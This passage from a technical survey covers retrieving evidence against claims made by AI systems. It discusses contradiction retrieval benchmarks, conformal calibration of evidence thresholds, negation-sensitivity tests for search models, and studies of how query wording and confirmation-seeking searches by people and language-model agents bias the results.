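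A model could also learn a different shortcut, finding the false passage in each group instead of the one that disagrees with the query. The paraphrases in these collections are mostly true and the contradictions are mostly false, and Sparacino and colleagues warn that embedding models may detect when a rewritten text conflicts with common knowledge. This shortcut would be useless to a rater checking a false claim, since passages that contradict the claim should be true. A test that also used the false versions as queries would help show whether a model relies on it.

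Developers write contradictions because natural ones are scarce. *eTracer* (2026) describes a project in which annotators compared 700 human-written answers with the documents they cited. They found 4,565 supporting pairs of sentences and only 94 contradicting ones, then had to construct more. (The writers had presumably chosen documents that agreed with them, so the proportion elsewhere could be higher.)

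### What later systems changed

General-purpose embedding models have since beaten SparseCL's best ArguAna score of 0.813. Google's *Gemini Embedding* (2025) reached 0.864 and *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) reached 0.836, but *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports only 0.696 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. These scores are weak evidence that a model can find contradictions, because ArguAna's counter-arguments are so similar to its queries. The scores may also depend on the exact texts in the test. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reports that three models scored about 0.04 to 0.08 lower on altered versions of ArguAna.

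Sparacino and colleagues instead trained embedding models to follow instructions about which side to retrieve. Training Qwen3-Embedding-8B on pairs of opposing arguments about the same claim cut the share of its results that took the wrong side from 39.7% to 2%. But on another set of arguments, the share that took the requested side on a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, so a rater who asked for evidence against power posing might get an argument against something else.

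Adding off-topic arguments to the training data, along with artificial arguments that keep the same facts but reverse whether they support the claim, repaired some of the damage. On a third set, off-topic results fell from 11.7% to 7.8%. Applying an ordinary reranker to the fine-tuned model's results raised wrong-side results from 2% to 35.3%, apparently because the reranker also scored arguments higher for sharing a topic. Sparacino and colleagues did not test their models on ArguAna or against SparseCL, so it isn't clear which approach is better.

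Both approaches still have to work on large, untidy collections. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical system developed on SciFact's roughly 5,000 abstracts. The system used BM25 to fetch candidates, kept sentences with explicit negation, and ran a classifier on them. On SciFact it scored 0.750 for contradictions, on a measure that gives 1 when the first correct result is at the top and 0.5 when it is second. In a shared test on PubMed, with about 30 million documents, it scored 8.57 out of 100 for contradictions, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The two measures aren't comparable, but 8.57 is a poor score, even though it was the second-best of any team.

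The results from Sahoo and colleagues give a good reason to filter for contradictions after fetching, but only a weak reason to avoid dense retrieval. They concluded that vector search loses negation, yet dense retrieval with the same negation filter scored 0.766 on SciFact, slightly above BM25. The dense system that scored only 0.023 also used a different formula to rank its candidates.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

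Once a system has fetched candidate passages, conformal prediction can use labelled examples to set the classifier's confidence threshold so that the miss rate stays below a chosen level. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) applies this method separately to supporting and refuting passages.

To calibrate the refuting side, a developer needs claims for which people have marked at least one refuting passage among those fetched. The classifier gives each marked passage a probability of refuting its claim, and the system subtracts this from 1, so a low score means strong counter-evidence. For each claim, it keeps only the lowest score among the marked passages. It then sorts these scores across the $n$ calibration claims and uses the $k$-th smallest as its threshold, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate:

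$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 19 claims and a 10% error rate, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.65, the system shows every new passage with a score of 0.65 or less, which means a refuting probability of at least 35%.

The guarantee comes from counting. Suppose a new claim also has a refuting passage among those fetched, and that it resembles the calibration claims closely enough that any order of the 20 claims was equally likely (exchangeability). Its best score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are sorted. The system misses the evidence only if the new score lands in one of the last two places, and the chance of that is at most 2/20, or 10%. In general,

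$$\Pr(\text{at least one true refuting passage is shown}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. A poor classifier gives the true passages worse scores, so the threshold becomes looser and the system shows more passages. With eight or fewer calibration claims, the system can guarantee a 10% error rate only by showing everything it fetched.

The same procedure works for supporting passages. If each side has a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one side fails is at most 10%. So when both kinds of evidence are available, both columns contain valid evidence at least 90% of the time.

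### How well the guarantee held

Jenkins and Cardei calibrated the system on 2,000 VitaminC claims and tested it on 2,000 others, adding six unrelated passages to each claim's labelled passages. One claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. The system put a version of a Wikipedia paragraph that gave 40,625 cases under support, and a version that gave 40,627 under refutation.

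With the error rate set to 10%, it included a true supporting passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one and a true refuting passage for 92.9%. With a fixed probability cutoff of 70%, those rates were only 75.2% and 54.2%. With each side's error rate set to 5%, it included both kinds of passage for 92.1% of the 1,196 claims that had evidence on both sides, just above the guaranteed 90%.

However, the columns contained many wrong passages. At the 5% setting, the average support column held 4.87 passages, and only about a third of them supported the claim. At 10%, the system accepted any passage with a support probability above about 8%. A fixed cutoff tuned on the test answers produced columns of almost the same size and coverage, which shows that calibration finds a suitable threshold but doesn't make the classifier better at separating good passages from bad.

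This was clearer with a weaker classifier. The software still included supporting evidence for 87.7% of claims at the 10% setting, close to the target, but the average column grew from 3.26 passages to 6.71. Its accuracy in choosing a verdict by comparing the strongest passage on each side fell from about 90% to 52%.

On FEVER the guarantee failed, although Jenkins and Cardei had calibrated the system on other FEVER claims. With a target of 80%, it included a refuting passage for only 67.3% of the claims that had one. They suggest that claims about different Wikipedia pages varied in difficulty and that the calibration and test claims covered different pages. At a target of 90%, shuffling the claims raised the average for refuting passages from 81.5% to 83.6%, still well short of the target. If shuffling had really mixed the calibration and test claims, the guarantee should have held on average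 despite any differences between pages, so something else probably separated the two groups.

Using a threshold from one dataset on another is also risky. A support threshold set on FEVER for 90% coverage reached only 77.9% on VitaminC. A developer who wants the guarantee for raters needs labelled claims of the kind those raters will see, and new ones when the questions change. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across claims. A system could meet its overall target by including counter-evidence for nearly every claim about a number, yet miss it for many hedged claims about psychology.

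### Evidence that the search never fetched

The guarantee applies only after retrieval, so it can't make up for passages that the search missed. Suppose a search retrieves a refuting passage for 60% of the claims that have one, and the conformal threshold keeps such a passage for 90% of those. The system then shows counter-evidence for only 54% of the claims that have it, even though the conformal step meets its guarantee.

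The guarantee also doesn't cover claims that have no counter-evidence, for which a looser threshold only adds false alarms. It doesn't apply to the final verdict either, because a passage that truly refutes the claim can appear in the refuting column while a passage wrongly marked as support gets a higher probability. A refuting passage can also be wrong itself, for example if it gives an outdated sales figure.

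The guarantee also covers only one good passage per side. At the 10% setting on VitaminC, the system included every supporting passage for only 45.7% of claims. Jenkins and Cardei describe a stricter version that calibrates on the worst-scoring marked passage for each claim instead of the best. This raised the figure to 91.6%, but the average column grew to 8.31 passages. For power posing, the ordinary version could meet the guarantee by showing just one of the four failed replications.

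Jenkins and Cardei also tried the system in a small live pipeline. They turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, used BM25 to fetch eight passages for each question, and had a language model write answers, which it split into 194 claims. The search found no supporting passage for 176 of these claims, partly because many of the "claims" were remarks that the context lacked the answer. The system included refuting evidence in 35 of the 36 cases where it was present. But for all 142 claims with no relevant evidence on either side, it put something in at least one column and gave a verdict.

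## Paired-text tests: do search models notice that a passage says the opposite?

Ordinary documents make it hard to measure whether a search fetches opposing passages. Two articles that disagree about power posing also differ in length, vocabulary and style, and any of these could explain why one ranks above the other. Paired-text tests remove these other differences by comparing a passage with a copy that changes only the words that carry the claim, so that it says the opposite. If a search model scores the two versions differently for the same query, the changed words must be the cause.

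### NevIR and its successors

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023), in *NevIR*, built 2,556 such pairs. Each pair contains a natural paragraph with a negation and a version that people had edited to undo the negation or change its scope. In one pair, the original says that steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the edited version says that this happened throughout both countries. Paid workers then wrote two questions per pair, each answered by only one of the paragraphs. For the coin example, they asked which countries replaced nickel with iron alloys and which did not. Workers couldn't use any word that appeared in only one of the paragraphs, so simple word matching doesn't help.

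A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right paragraph first for both questions. Random ordering does this 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation puts the same paragraph first both times and scores zero, so a score well below 25% means the model mostly kept the same order for both questions.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, confirmed the original scores and added newer models, including general-purpose language models prompted to put the passages in order.

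| Type of model | Best example | Pairs with both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | TF-IDF, a relative of BM25 | 2.0% |
| Dense retriever, 2023 test | multi-qa-mpnet | 11.1% |
| Dense retriever, 2025 test | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Reranker, 2023 test | MonoT5 3B | 50.6% |
| Reranker, 2025 test | Jina reranker v2 | 65.2% |
| Prompted language model, 2025 test | o3-mini | 77.3% |

The dense retrievers of 2023 did badly because they gave the two paragraphs nearly identical vectors, a problem that SparseCL's sparsity score is meant to address. Rerankers did better, but when they got a pair wrong, they usually ranked the paragraph with the negation higher for both questions. A counter-evidence search that used such a reranker might promote passages containing "not" even when the claim was itself negative.

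The gap between o3-mini and people is probably smaller than it looks. Weller and colleagues put human performance at 100%, but that figure comes from three people getting ten pairs right. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) had people review 76 of the queries. The reviewers called 19 ties and left four unresolved. Of the 52 clear preferences that they compared with the official answers, five contradicted those answers.

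Training on NevIR raised multi-qa-mpnet's score on that test from 11.1% to about 50%, but its score on MS MARCO, a set of ordinary search questions, fell to 0.06 out of 1. When van den Elsen and colleagues instead chose the point in training that best balanced the two tests, the model scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO. For three of the four types of model they trained, the gains also failed to carry over to a second negation test, which suggests that those models had learned patterns specific to one dataset.

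A cheaper remedy changes the scoring and leaves the model alone. *NSFL* (2026) doubles a document's score for the negated query and subtracts its score for the positive one:

$$S'(q_{\text{neg}}, d) = 2S(q_{\text{neg}}, d) - S(q_{\text{pos}}, d)$$

Suppose one passage scores 0.82 for the positive query and 0.80 for the negated one, and its twin scores 0.79 and 0.795 (invented figures). Ordinary scoring wrongly ranks the first passage higher for the negated query, by 0.80 to 0.795. The adjusted scores are 0.78 and 0.80, so the twin moves ahead. On NevIR, this adjustment raised the share of pairs with both queries ranked correctly by 19 to 25 percentage points. A counter-evidence search could try it too, since it already has the claim and can write the negation. But the formula magnifies any difference between the two scores, including those unrelated to meaning. NevIR only tests choices between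 twins, so it doesn't measure how much this would harm results in a large collection.

Ranking the right twin above the other also helps little if both sit far down the results. Bian and colleagues searched a collection of 2,081 NevIR passages with a mixture of dense and lexical retrieval. Both twins appeared in the first ten results for 93% of queries, at average ranks of about 4. The right twin ranked higher for 52% of individual queries, but for both queries in only 11% of pairs.

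They then trained a small ranking model on the twins alone. It chose the right twin slightly more often, for 57% of queries, but the average rank of the right passage fell from 4 to 92, presumably because training had included no other passages. Raters wouldn't scroll that far, but a test of only the choice between twins would have shown an improvement.

Reranking the first 20 results worked much better. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open language model, ranked 59% of pairs correctly and put the right passage first for 59% of queries, up from 34%. The model graded each passage from 0 to 4. For 27% of queries it gave both twins the same grade, usually the highest, and those queries accounted for 61% of the remaining errors.

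### Edited documents in a large collection

Abrishamchian and colleagues built a far larger set of pairs, CoverageBench-Negate. They started from CoverageBench, which has 284 topics, a list of claims that a full answer on each topic should include, and labels showing which documents support which claims. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, negated each of the 3,496 claims. Then, for each of 116,842 links between a claim and a supporting document, it found the exact words that supported the claim and rewrote only those. In one document, a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" became a statement that it often remains elevated.

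For 36% of the links, the model found no exact words to rewrite. Another 10% were excluded because the negation conflicted with another claim in the same topic or the edit failed its checks. That left 63,372 pairs.

A second language model, Gemma, confirmed for 78% of the pairs that the edited document supported the negation, no longer supported the original claim and was otherwise intact. Two people audited 120 pairs. One judged the negation a genuine contradiction in 90% of cases and the other in 78%. They disagreed more about whether the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim. One judged that it had in 88% of cases and the other in 58%. A quarter of the audited pairs had failed an automatic check, so the full set may have fewer flaws than the audited sample, but some edited documents probably still contain support for the original claim.

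The query in this test was the original CoverageBench topic, not the claim or its negation, which is important for interpreting the results. A question about how children recover from infections (an invented example) gives no reason to prefer a document in which the white cell count returns to normal over one in which it stays high. Both are relevant, so an ideal search would return both.

The table shows how often each retriever scored the original document higher than its edited version. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of the 63,372 pairs in which both versions reached the top 1,000 results.

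| Retriever | Smallest edits (under 2% of the text) | Largest edits (over 25%) | All edits | Both versions in first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.9% | 61.4% | 68.8% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 58.1% | 60.5% | 56.0% | 69% |
| Jina v5 small | 56.3% | 55.2% | 52.2% | 66% |

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes the twins far better than the dense retrievers do. BM25 does give the twins different scores, but those scores depend only on query words and document length. An edit that removes a query word, or lengthens the document by adding a few other words, will slightly lower the score. This would explain why the originals score higher without assuming that BM25 is sensitive to meaning, though nobody has tested this explanation.

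The dense retrievers' near-chance figures are fairly encouraging for finding counter-evidence. A retriever that scores both passages in a pair alike will tend to return both, leaving the stance classifier to separate them. BM25's preference for the original doesn't help the searcher, because the query didn't specify that version. If the original contains the claim an AI system has cited, this preference makes the opposing version slightly harder to find.

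The benchmark also measures coverage, the share of a topic's claims that appear in the first 20 results. When Abrishamchian and colleagues added the edited documents to the collection and the negated claims to the list of claims to find, coverage fell by 0.145 for BM25 and by about 0.18 for each of the two dense retrievers. The relative drops were similar, at 21% for BM25 and 23 to 24% for the dense retrievers. The researchers take this as a sign that retrievers don't rank documents for negated claims the way they rank those for the original claims.

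However, much of the drop may come from the set-up. The list of wanted claims nearly doubled while the number of results stayed at 20. An original document can support several claims, but each edited copy flips only one, so covering ten negated claims takes about ten edited documents. Even a search with no preference between an original and its edited copy would therefore probably lose coverage.

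### When the underlying model already has an answer

Abrishamchian and colleagues assumed that the negated claims in CoverageBench-Negate conflict with what search models learned in training, but did not check this. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) measured it directly in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*. Developers build dense retrievers from language models, which can supply many facts without searching. A retriever may therefore rank passages by whether they match the answer its underlying model would give, instead of by whether they address the question.

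One of their questions asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy. The two candidate passages are "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Before any retrieval, they had the model complete the phrase "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and compared the probabilities of the two countries:

$$x = \log p(\text{India}) - \log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.002, x would be log 200, or about 5.3. For each of eight retrievers, Avigad and colleagues sampled 1,000 facts for which x was above zero, meaning that the model gave the recorded answer the higher probability.

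Every retriever gave the higher score to the passage with the expected answer more than half the time, from 62.5% for DPR, an early dense retriever, to 94.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Qwen3's rate reached 99% on the half of the facts where its expectation was strongest. The score gap also grew with x, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

A harder version compared a passage that addressed the question with one that only mentioned the expected answer. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, the passages were "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" and "Mukul Roy died in India". Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the irrelevant passage higher in 65% of cases, and the other retrievers did so in 37 to 57%. The rate varied widely by question type. Qwen3-Embedding-8B never made this error on questions about diplomatic relations but always made it on questions about what kind of thing something is,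 so the choice of substitute sentence evidently matters a lot.

The same Qwen3 model barely distinguished the twins in CoverageBench-Negate. The two tests differ in ways that should produce this contrast. Avigad and colleagues used one-sentence passages, asked directly about the fact that varied, and kept only facts on which the model was already biased one way. In CoverageBench-Negate, the flipped words might be 1% of a long document, and the query was about the broader topic. A search for counter-evidence is closer to Avigad and colleagues' test when it works with short passages and a specific claim, as most such systems do.

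When an AI system makes a false claim, this bias helps the rater if the retriever's underlying model learned the truth, because it then favours the refutation. But if the claim is a popular one that the retriever's model also learned, the bias favours pages that repeat it and ranks the refutation lower. The second case is worrying because the two models probably learned from much of the same text.

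Template sentences exaggerate the effect, and the rates apply only to facts selected in this way. But Avigad and colleagues also tested natural passages, using questions with several correct answers. All the retrievers they evaluated tended to rank evidence for answers that fit the model's prior above evidence for equally correct answers that didn't.

### Short, early and literal matches

Dense retrievers also respond to features of a passage that are unrelated to its content. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested these features one at a time, with 250 pairs of documents per test. Retrievers scored an evidence sentence higher on its own than when the rest of its article followed it. They also scored the same evidence higher at the start of a document than at the end. Documents scored higher when they spelled a name exactly as the query did than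 when they used a variant spelling, and higher still when they repeated the name.

They then paired a document that combined these features but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeated the title twice and added that the game got mixed reviews. The second named the publisher in the middle of unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across eight retrieval models, the document with the answer scored higher in only 0.4% to 8% of pairs.

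No real document looks like either of these, so the figures describe a worst case. The individual preferences matter more for counter-evidence, because they all put it at a disadvantage. A web page headed "Power posing raises testosterone" is short, opens with the claim and uses the words of the query. A failed replication may report the hormone result halfway through a long paper, in different words. Splitting papers into short passages would reduce the disadvantage, but the wording would still differ.

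Rewriting the query appears to fix much of this bias. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) reran four of the tests on six retrievers and found a significant bias in 21 of the 24 combinations. When a language model rephrased the query first, the number dropped to 13, and the average strength of the bias fell by 54%.

Both studies report a t-statistic, which divides the average difference between paired scores by its standard error. This makes it an ambiguous measure, because it falls if the preference shrinks but also if the scores become noisier. Goyal and colleagues traced the improvement from simple rewriting to noisier scores. Searching with an imaginary answer written by a model did weaken the link between scores and surface features, but the overall reduction was only 20 to 30%. Simple rewriting also failed when several biases acted together. The preference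 for short documents was the most persistent under every method, probably because it is encoded in the document's vector, which a new query can't change.

### Natural disagreement

A passage edited to say the opposite is unusually easy to retrieve because it shares nearly every word with the original. A search that finds one will usually find the other, as the average ranks of about 4 in Bian and colleagues' test show. A real replication shares only the subject. Weller and colleagues acknowledged that their pairs came without a large collection and so couldn't measure recall, the most important measure for a counter-evidence search. The pairs are also balanced one to one, whereas a popular claim may have hundreds of pages repeating it and only a handful contradicting it.

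In another way, the pairs are too hard, because the two passages differ by only a few words. The title of a failed replication often states the failure, and the article discusses it throughout. A model that can't tell paired passages apart may still recognize that such an article contradicts the original finding.

The flip also tends to be blunter than real disagreement. Sahoo and colleagues point out that biomedical papers often contradict each other through hedging or conditions on who was studied, as when one paper links a biomarker to a disease and another finds no association after adjusting for other factors. Their own system's negation filter, a list of 23 patterns such as "no evidence of", suits text in which someone has inserted a "not". It would probably discard "Testosterone levels were similar in the two groups", though a researcher might well report a failed replication of power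 posing that way.

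## Studies of query wording: searches that confirm and searches that try to disconfirm

Paired-text tests hold the query fixed and change the passage. A system that looks for counter-evidence must also write the query, and the wording can determine which side of a question the results support. People tend to word searches in line with what they already believe, and some language models do too.

### How people word their searches

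*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as the health effects of caffeine, then wrote a Google search to learn more. Someone who thinks caffeine is unhealthy might type "caffeine health risks". A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each search leaned.

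Searches leaned only slightly towards people's beliefs, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24 across six topics. Most searches didn't lean either way. The share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus.

The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm a belief, and excluding them barely changed the result, so most of the slant seems unintentional.

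Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google using one of two opposite queries, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterward, the two groups held different beliefs on all six topics, with gaps ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The researchers also showed other people the same page of caffeine results under three different queries and found no difference in beliefs, so the search results changed people's beliefs rather than the wording of the query.

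The effect was smaller when people chose a food or drink themselves. Those who saw results about its benefits rated it 4.30 on average, against 3.62 for those who saw results about its risks. The paper gives this effect as 1.97 standard deviations, but that must be a mistake, because its t-statistic of 4.51, with 672 degrees of freedom, implies about 2 × 4.51/√672 = 0.35.

Leung and Urminsky found a similar gap when they replaced the Google results with answers from ChatGPT-3.5. People's beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation, depending on the query. The answers included some counter-evidence, but evidently not enough to cancel their slant. The answer about the benefits of caffeine, for instance, had a sentence saying that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

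### What happened when the results were broader

Relying on users to correct for one-sided queries didn't work well. People who searched twice were no less attached to their starting beliefs than people who searched once, although this study had only 130 participants. In another study, people were asked before they searched to consider how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap in beliefs between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

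Changing the results was more promising. Leung and Urminsky built a search tool that alternated results for a person's own query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who used it rated caffeine 4.72 on average, compared with 4.22 for people who saw only their own results. In a similar test, a chatbot instructed to give a balanced view shifted beliefs about age and thinking ability from 3.40 to 3.98. In both tests, people found the broader results just as useful and relevant. A counter-evidence column works much like the alternating list, because the system runs a query the reader didn't think of.

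However, these studies measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Nobody knows whether 4.72 is a more accurate rating for caffeine than 4.22. People also kept most of their starting beliefs. In a study of 751 people, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards among those who used their own query, and 0.55 among those who used a balanced one. Leung and Urminsky add that broader results may have little effect on people with fixed views and can increase exposure to misinformation on topics where it is common.

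### Queries that attract misinformation

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied breast cancer searches on TikTok. The researchers set up 30 new accounts and searched for 84 phrases in three styles. Some phrases were medical ("core needle biopsy breast"), some came from alternative medicine ("breast swelling herbal remedies"), and some sought other patients' stories ("breast cancer not alone"). A language model then labelled the videos, of which 7,199 were about cancer.

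It flagged possible misinformation in about 54% of the cancer videos returned for alternative-medicine phrases, compared with 6 to 7% for medical phrases and 3 to 4% for patients' stories. For alternative-medicine searches about symptoms, the rate fell only from 64% in the first five results to 49% from the eleventh result onwards, so fetching more results for the same query would still have brought in plenty more misinformation.

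The gap doesn't isolate the effect of wording, since someone who asks for herbal remedies will get videos about them. The labels are also rough. The model saw one screenshot per video, and when people checked 50 of its labels, it had wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 videos they considered clean. Much of the 6 to 7% rate for medical phrases could be labelling error, but errors on that scale can't explain a rate of 54%.

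This audit shows a danger of automatically searching for evidence against a claim. If an AI system correctly advises someone with a suspicious breast lump to have a biopsy, a program looking for opposing views might search for "avoid biopsy breast lump", one of the alternative-medicine phrases Jamie and colleagues used. On a platform like TikTok, the "against" column could then fill with misinformation. A stance classifier wouldn't catch this, because the videos do oppose the claim.

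### When a model searches for its own claim

A system that has just answered "power posing raises testosterone" might try to check the answer by searching for that sentence. Lexical and dense searches both favour pages that repeat a claim, so ten agreeing pages can look like ten independent confirmations even if they all rely on the same 2010 paper.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, traced this problem through each stage of a search. They tested ten models on questions about invented people and events, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with 19 to 29 short documents. A keyword search returned up to three documents at a time, and the model chose which to open. It was limited to eight searches and openings in total. In one condition, the user added a wrong guess, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm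 not sure".

That remark cut the accuracy of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than 40 percentage points. For Luna, the share of trials in which any search returned a document supporting the right answer fell by 55.5 points. Luna tended to put the wrong name into its queries, and the keyword search returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for confirmation or just copying the user's words, but the user gets the same result either way.

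Other models failed after the search step or not at all. Qwen3-Next's searches still returned the counter-evidence most of the time, but it opened those documents much less often. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 15 to 22 points of accuracy even though their searches found the counter-evidence about as often as before. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The benefit of better queries would therefore range from large to almost none, depending on the model.

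A search for one's own claim can still be useful. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 1960 psychology experiment for language models. In the original, people see three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" learns little from testing 8, 10, 12, because that triple also fits the true rule, "any increasing numbers". Testing 1, 5, 20 would expose the mistake. Models that more often proposed triples violating their own guess also found the rule more often.

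But a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. Similarly, searching for "Power posing raises testosterone" may well bring back the failed replications today, because they discuss the same claim in much the same words. The claim itself is a reasonable first query, but it is not enough on its own.

### Five ways to search against a claim

The table shows five ways to look for evidence against the power-posing claim, with invented queries.

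| Strategy | Sample query | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the claim | power posing does not raise testosterone | Search engines may give "not" almost no weight |
| Ask a neutral question | what effect does power posing have on testosterone | The most common view can fill the results |
| Name a rival answer | power posing changes feelings but not hormones | Someone has to guess the rival |
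| Look for failed replications or criticism | power posing testosterone failed replication | Critics may be unreliable or discussing something else |
| Look for conditions under which it fails | power posing testosterone three minutes | Passages often limit the claim without refuting it |

Negation is the most obvious strategy, but it suits lexical retrieval badly. A common version of BM25 gives each query word a weight based on how many of the collection's $N$ documents contain it, where $n$ is that number:

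$$\text{weight} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5}\right)$$

If 6,000 of 10,000 documents contain "not" and 50 contain "testosterone", the weight of "not" is about 0.5 and that of "testosterone" about 5.3. Adding "not" to the query therefore barely changes the ranking, and some search engines discard the word. A query such as "no significant effect of power posing on testosterone" should do better. The query "power posing lowers testosterone" is a worse choice, since most evidence against the claim that power posing raises testosterone will report no change.

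A system can rewrite a user's query as a neutral question. Leung and Urminsky saw Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing turn "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". Bing didn't do this consistently, and slanted searches about caffeine still led to slanted beliefs. For questions of opinion, a system can also expand the query into several viewpoints. Neutral wording can't do much when a hundred pages in the collection repeat a claim and four dispute it.

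Searching for rival answers works best when only one answer can be right. If an AI system names the wrong winner of a prize, a search for the real winner will probably find a page that shows the error. The power-posing claim has no single rival, and a passage saying that poses change people's feelings doesn't rule out that poses also change hormones.

A search for failed replications or criticism uses words that signal dispute, like those *MIRAGE* adds to its queries. It works well for power posing, where researchers explicitly described their results as failed replications. It also carries the greatest risk of finding unreliable critics, as the breast-cancer audit suggests.

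The last strategy suits claims that are true only within limits. Someone who doubts the power-posing result might search for studies of women, or of people who held the pose for longer. Wadden and colleagues found that scientific claims and their evidence often differ in scope, so these searches should find useful material for many claims.

A developer could also let the model choose the strategy, or assign the search to a second model acting as challenger. Xiao and Yu added a single instruction telling models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. When the user had guessed wrong, the instruction raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and GLM-5's by 30. It lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 10.5 points, although MiniMax opened the counter-evidence more often. These comparisons covered only wrong guesses, so they don't show how often the instruction leads a model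 to abandon a right answer.

Jhaveri and colleagues' prompts had similarly mixed effects. One told models to change a property of their last triple to its opposite, and another told them to track two complementary rules. Among six models that reasoned at length before answering, the prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among five that answered directly, the first prompt helped a little, but the second lowered the average from 19% to 13%.

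### Searching with a claim and its negation

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, built a fact-checking system that uses a language model to negate a claim, then searches Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for both versions. It combines the most similar sentences from each search and passes them to another language model, which gives a verdict.

With PubMed as the source, adding the negated query raised the accuracy of Llama 70B on SciFact from 0.597 to 0.617. Four other models gained between 0.4 and 2.4 points. These gains are small. All the SciFact accuracies fit a test of 300 claims, on which Llama 70B's gain would amount to six more correct verdicts. The gains were sometimes larger with Google, at 1 to 4 points on AVeriTeC. On a set of political claims, searching PubMed for the negation slightly lowered the accuracy of all five models, which is unsurprising for a collection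 of biomedical abstracts. (The one large drop in the results, for Llama 70B on SciFact with Wikipedia, repeats the figures from an AVeriTeC row exactly and is probably a copying error.)

The printed examples of negations raise doubts about what the second query contributed. For the claim that 5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight, the "negation" is that 95% is not, which means the same thing. For the claim that a vitamin B12 deficiency increases homocysteine, the "negation" is that a surplus decreases it, which is compatible with the claim and arguably supports it. Searching for either negation could easily return more evidence for the original claim.

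Abrishamchian and colleagues used a check that could catch such mistakes. They had a language model check whether the claim and its negation could both be true and, if so, write a new negation, up to three times. A counter-evidence system could run the same check before it searches, though this would take an extra model call.

The system also combines the two sets of results in an odd way. According to the published formula, it keeps only the sentences that one search found and the other missed. If the claim retrieves sentences 1, 2 and 3, and its negation retrieves 2, 3 and 4, the system keeps 1 and 4. Because the two queries share most of their words, both will tend to find the most relevant sentences, so the system could drop a clear report of a failed replication. It then ranks the remaining sentences by similarity to the original claim, which favours sentences that repeat it.

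Verdict accuracy can't show whether query wording matters, because it doesn't measure whether the system found counter-evidence. A verdict on a true claim might improve because the second search found more support. Comparing the negated query with a second query that only paraphrases the claim would help. If the paraphrase improved verdicts just as much, the benefit would come from searching twice.

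### Searching with a draft answer

Huang and Deng (2026) made a similar comparison in *CounterRefine*. Their system answers short factual questions. It searches the web, drafts an answer, then searches again using the draft. The second round searches for the original question and for the question with the draft added. For questions about people, places, dates or numbers, it also searches for the draft alone. A language model then decides whether to keep or revise the answer. Software rejects a revision unless the model quotes a snippet that contains at least part of the new answer.

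One question was who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The system's draft answer was "Collin Roesler". In the second round of searches, the system found a list of recipients with Annick Bricaud for 2018 and corrected its answer.

Despite its name, the system searches with its own claim, and none of its queries negates the draft or proposes a rival answer. The same practice caused problems for GPT-5.6 Luna. It can still work for a question of this kind, which has one correct answer, because a page that connects the award with the wrong person may also name the right one. Searches about the effects of power posing lack this advantage.

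On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the extra step raised the share of correct answers from 63.7% to 67.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 67.3% to 73.1% with GPT-5. With Claude, it made only 8 correct answers wrong, but it corrected just 180 of the wrong ones, or about 11%.

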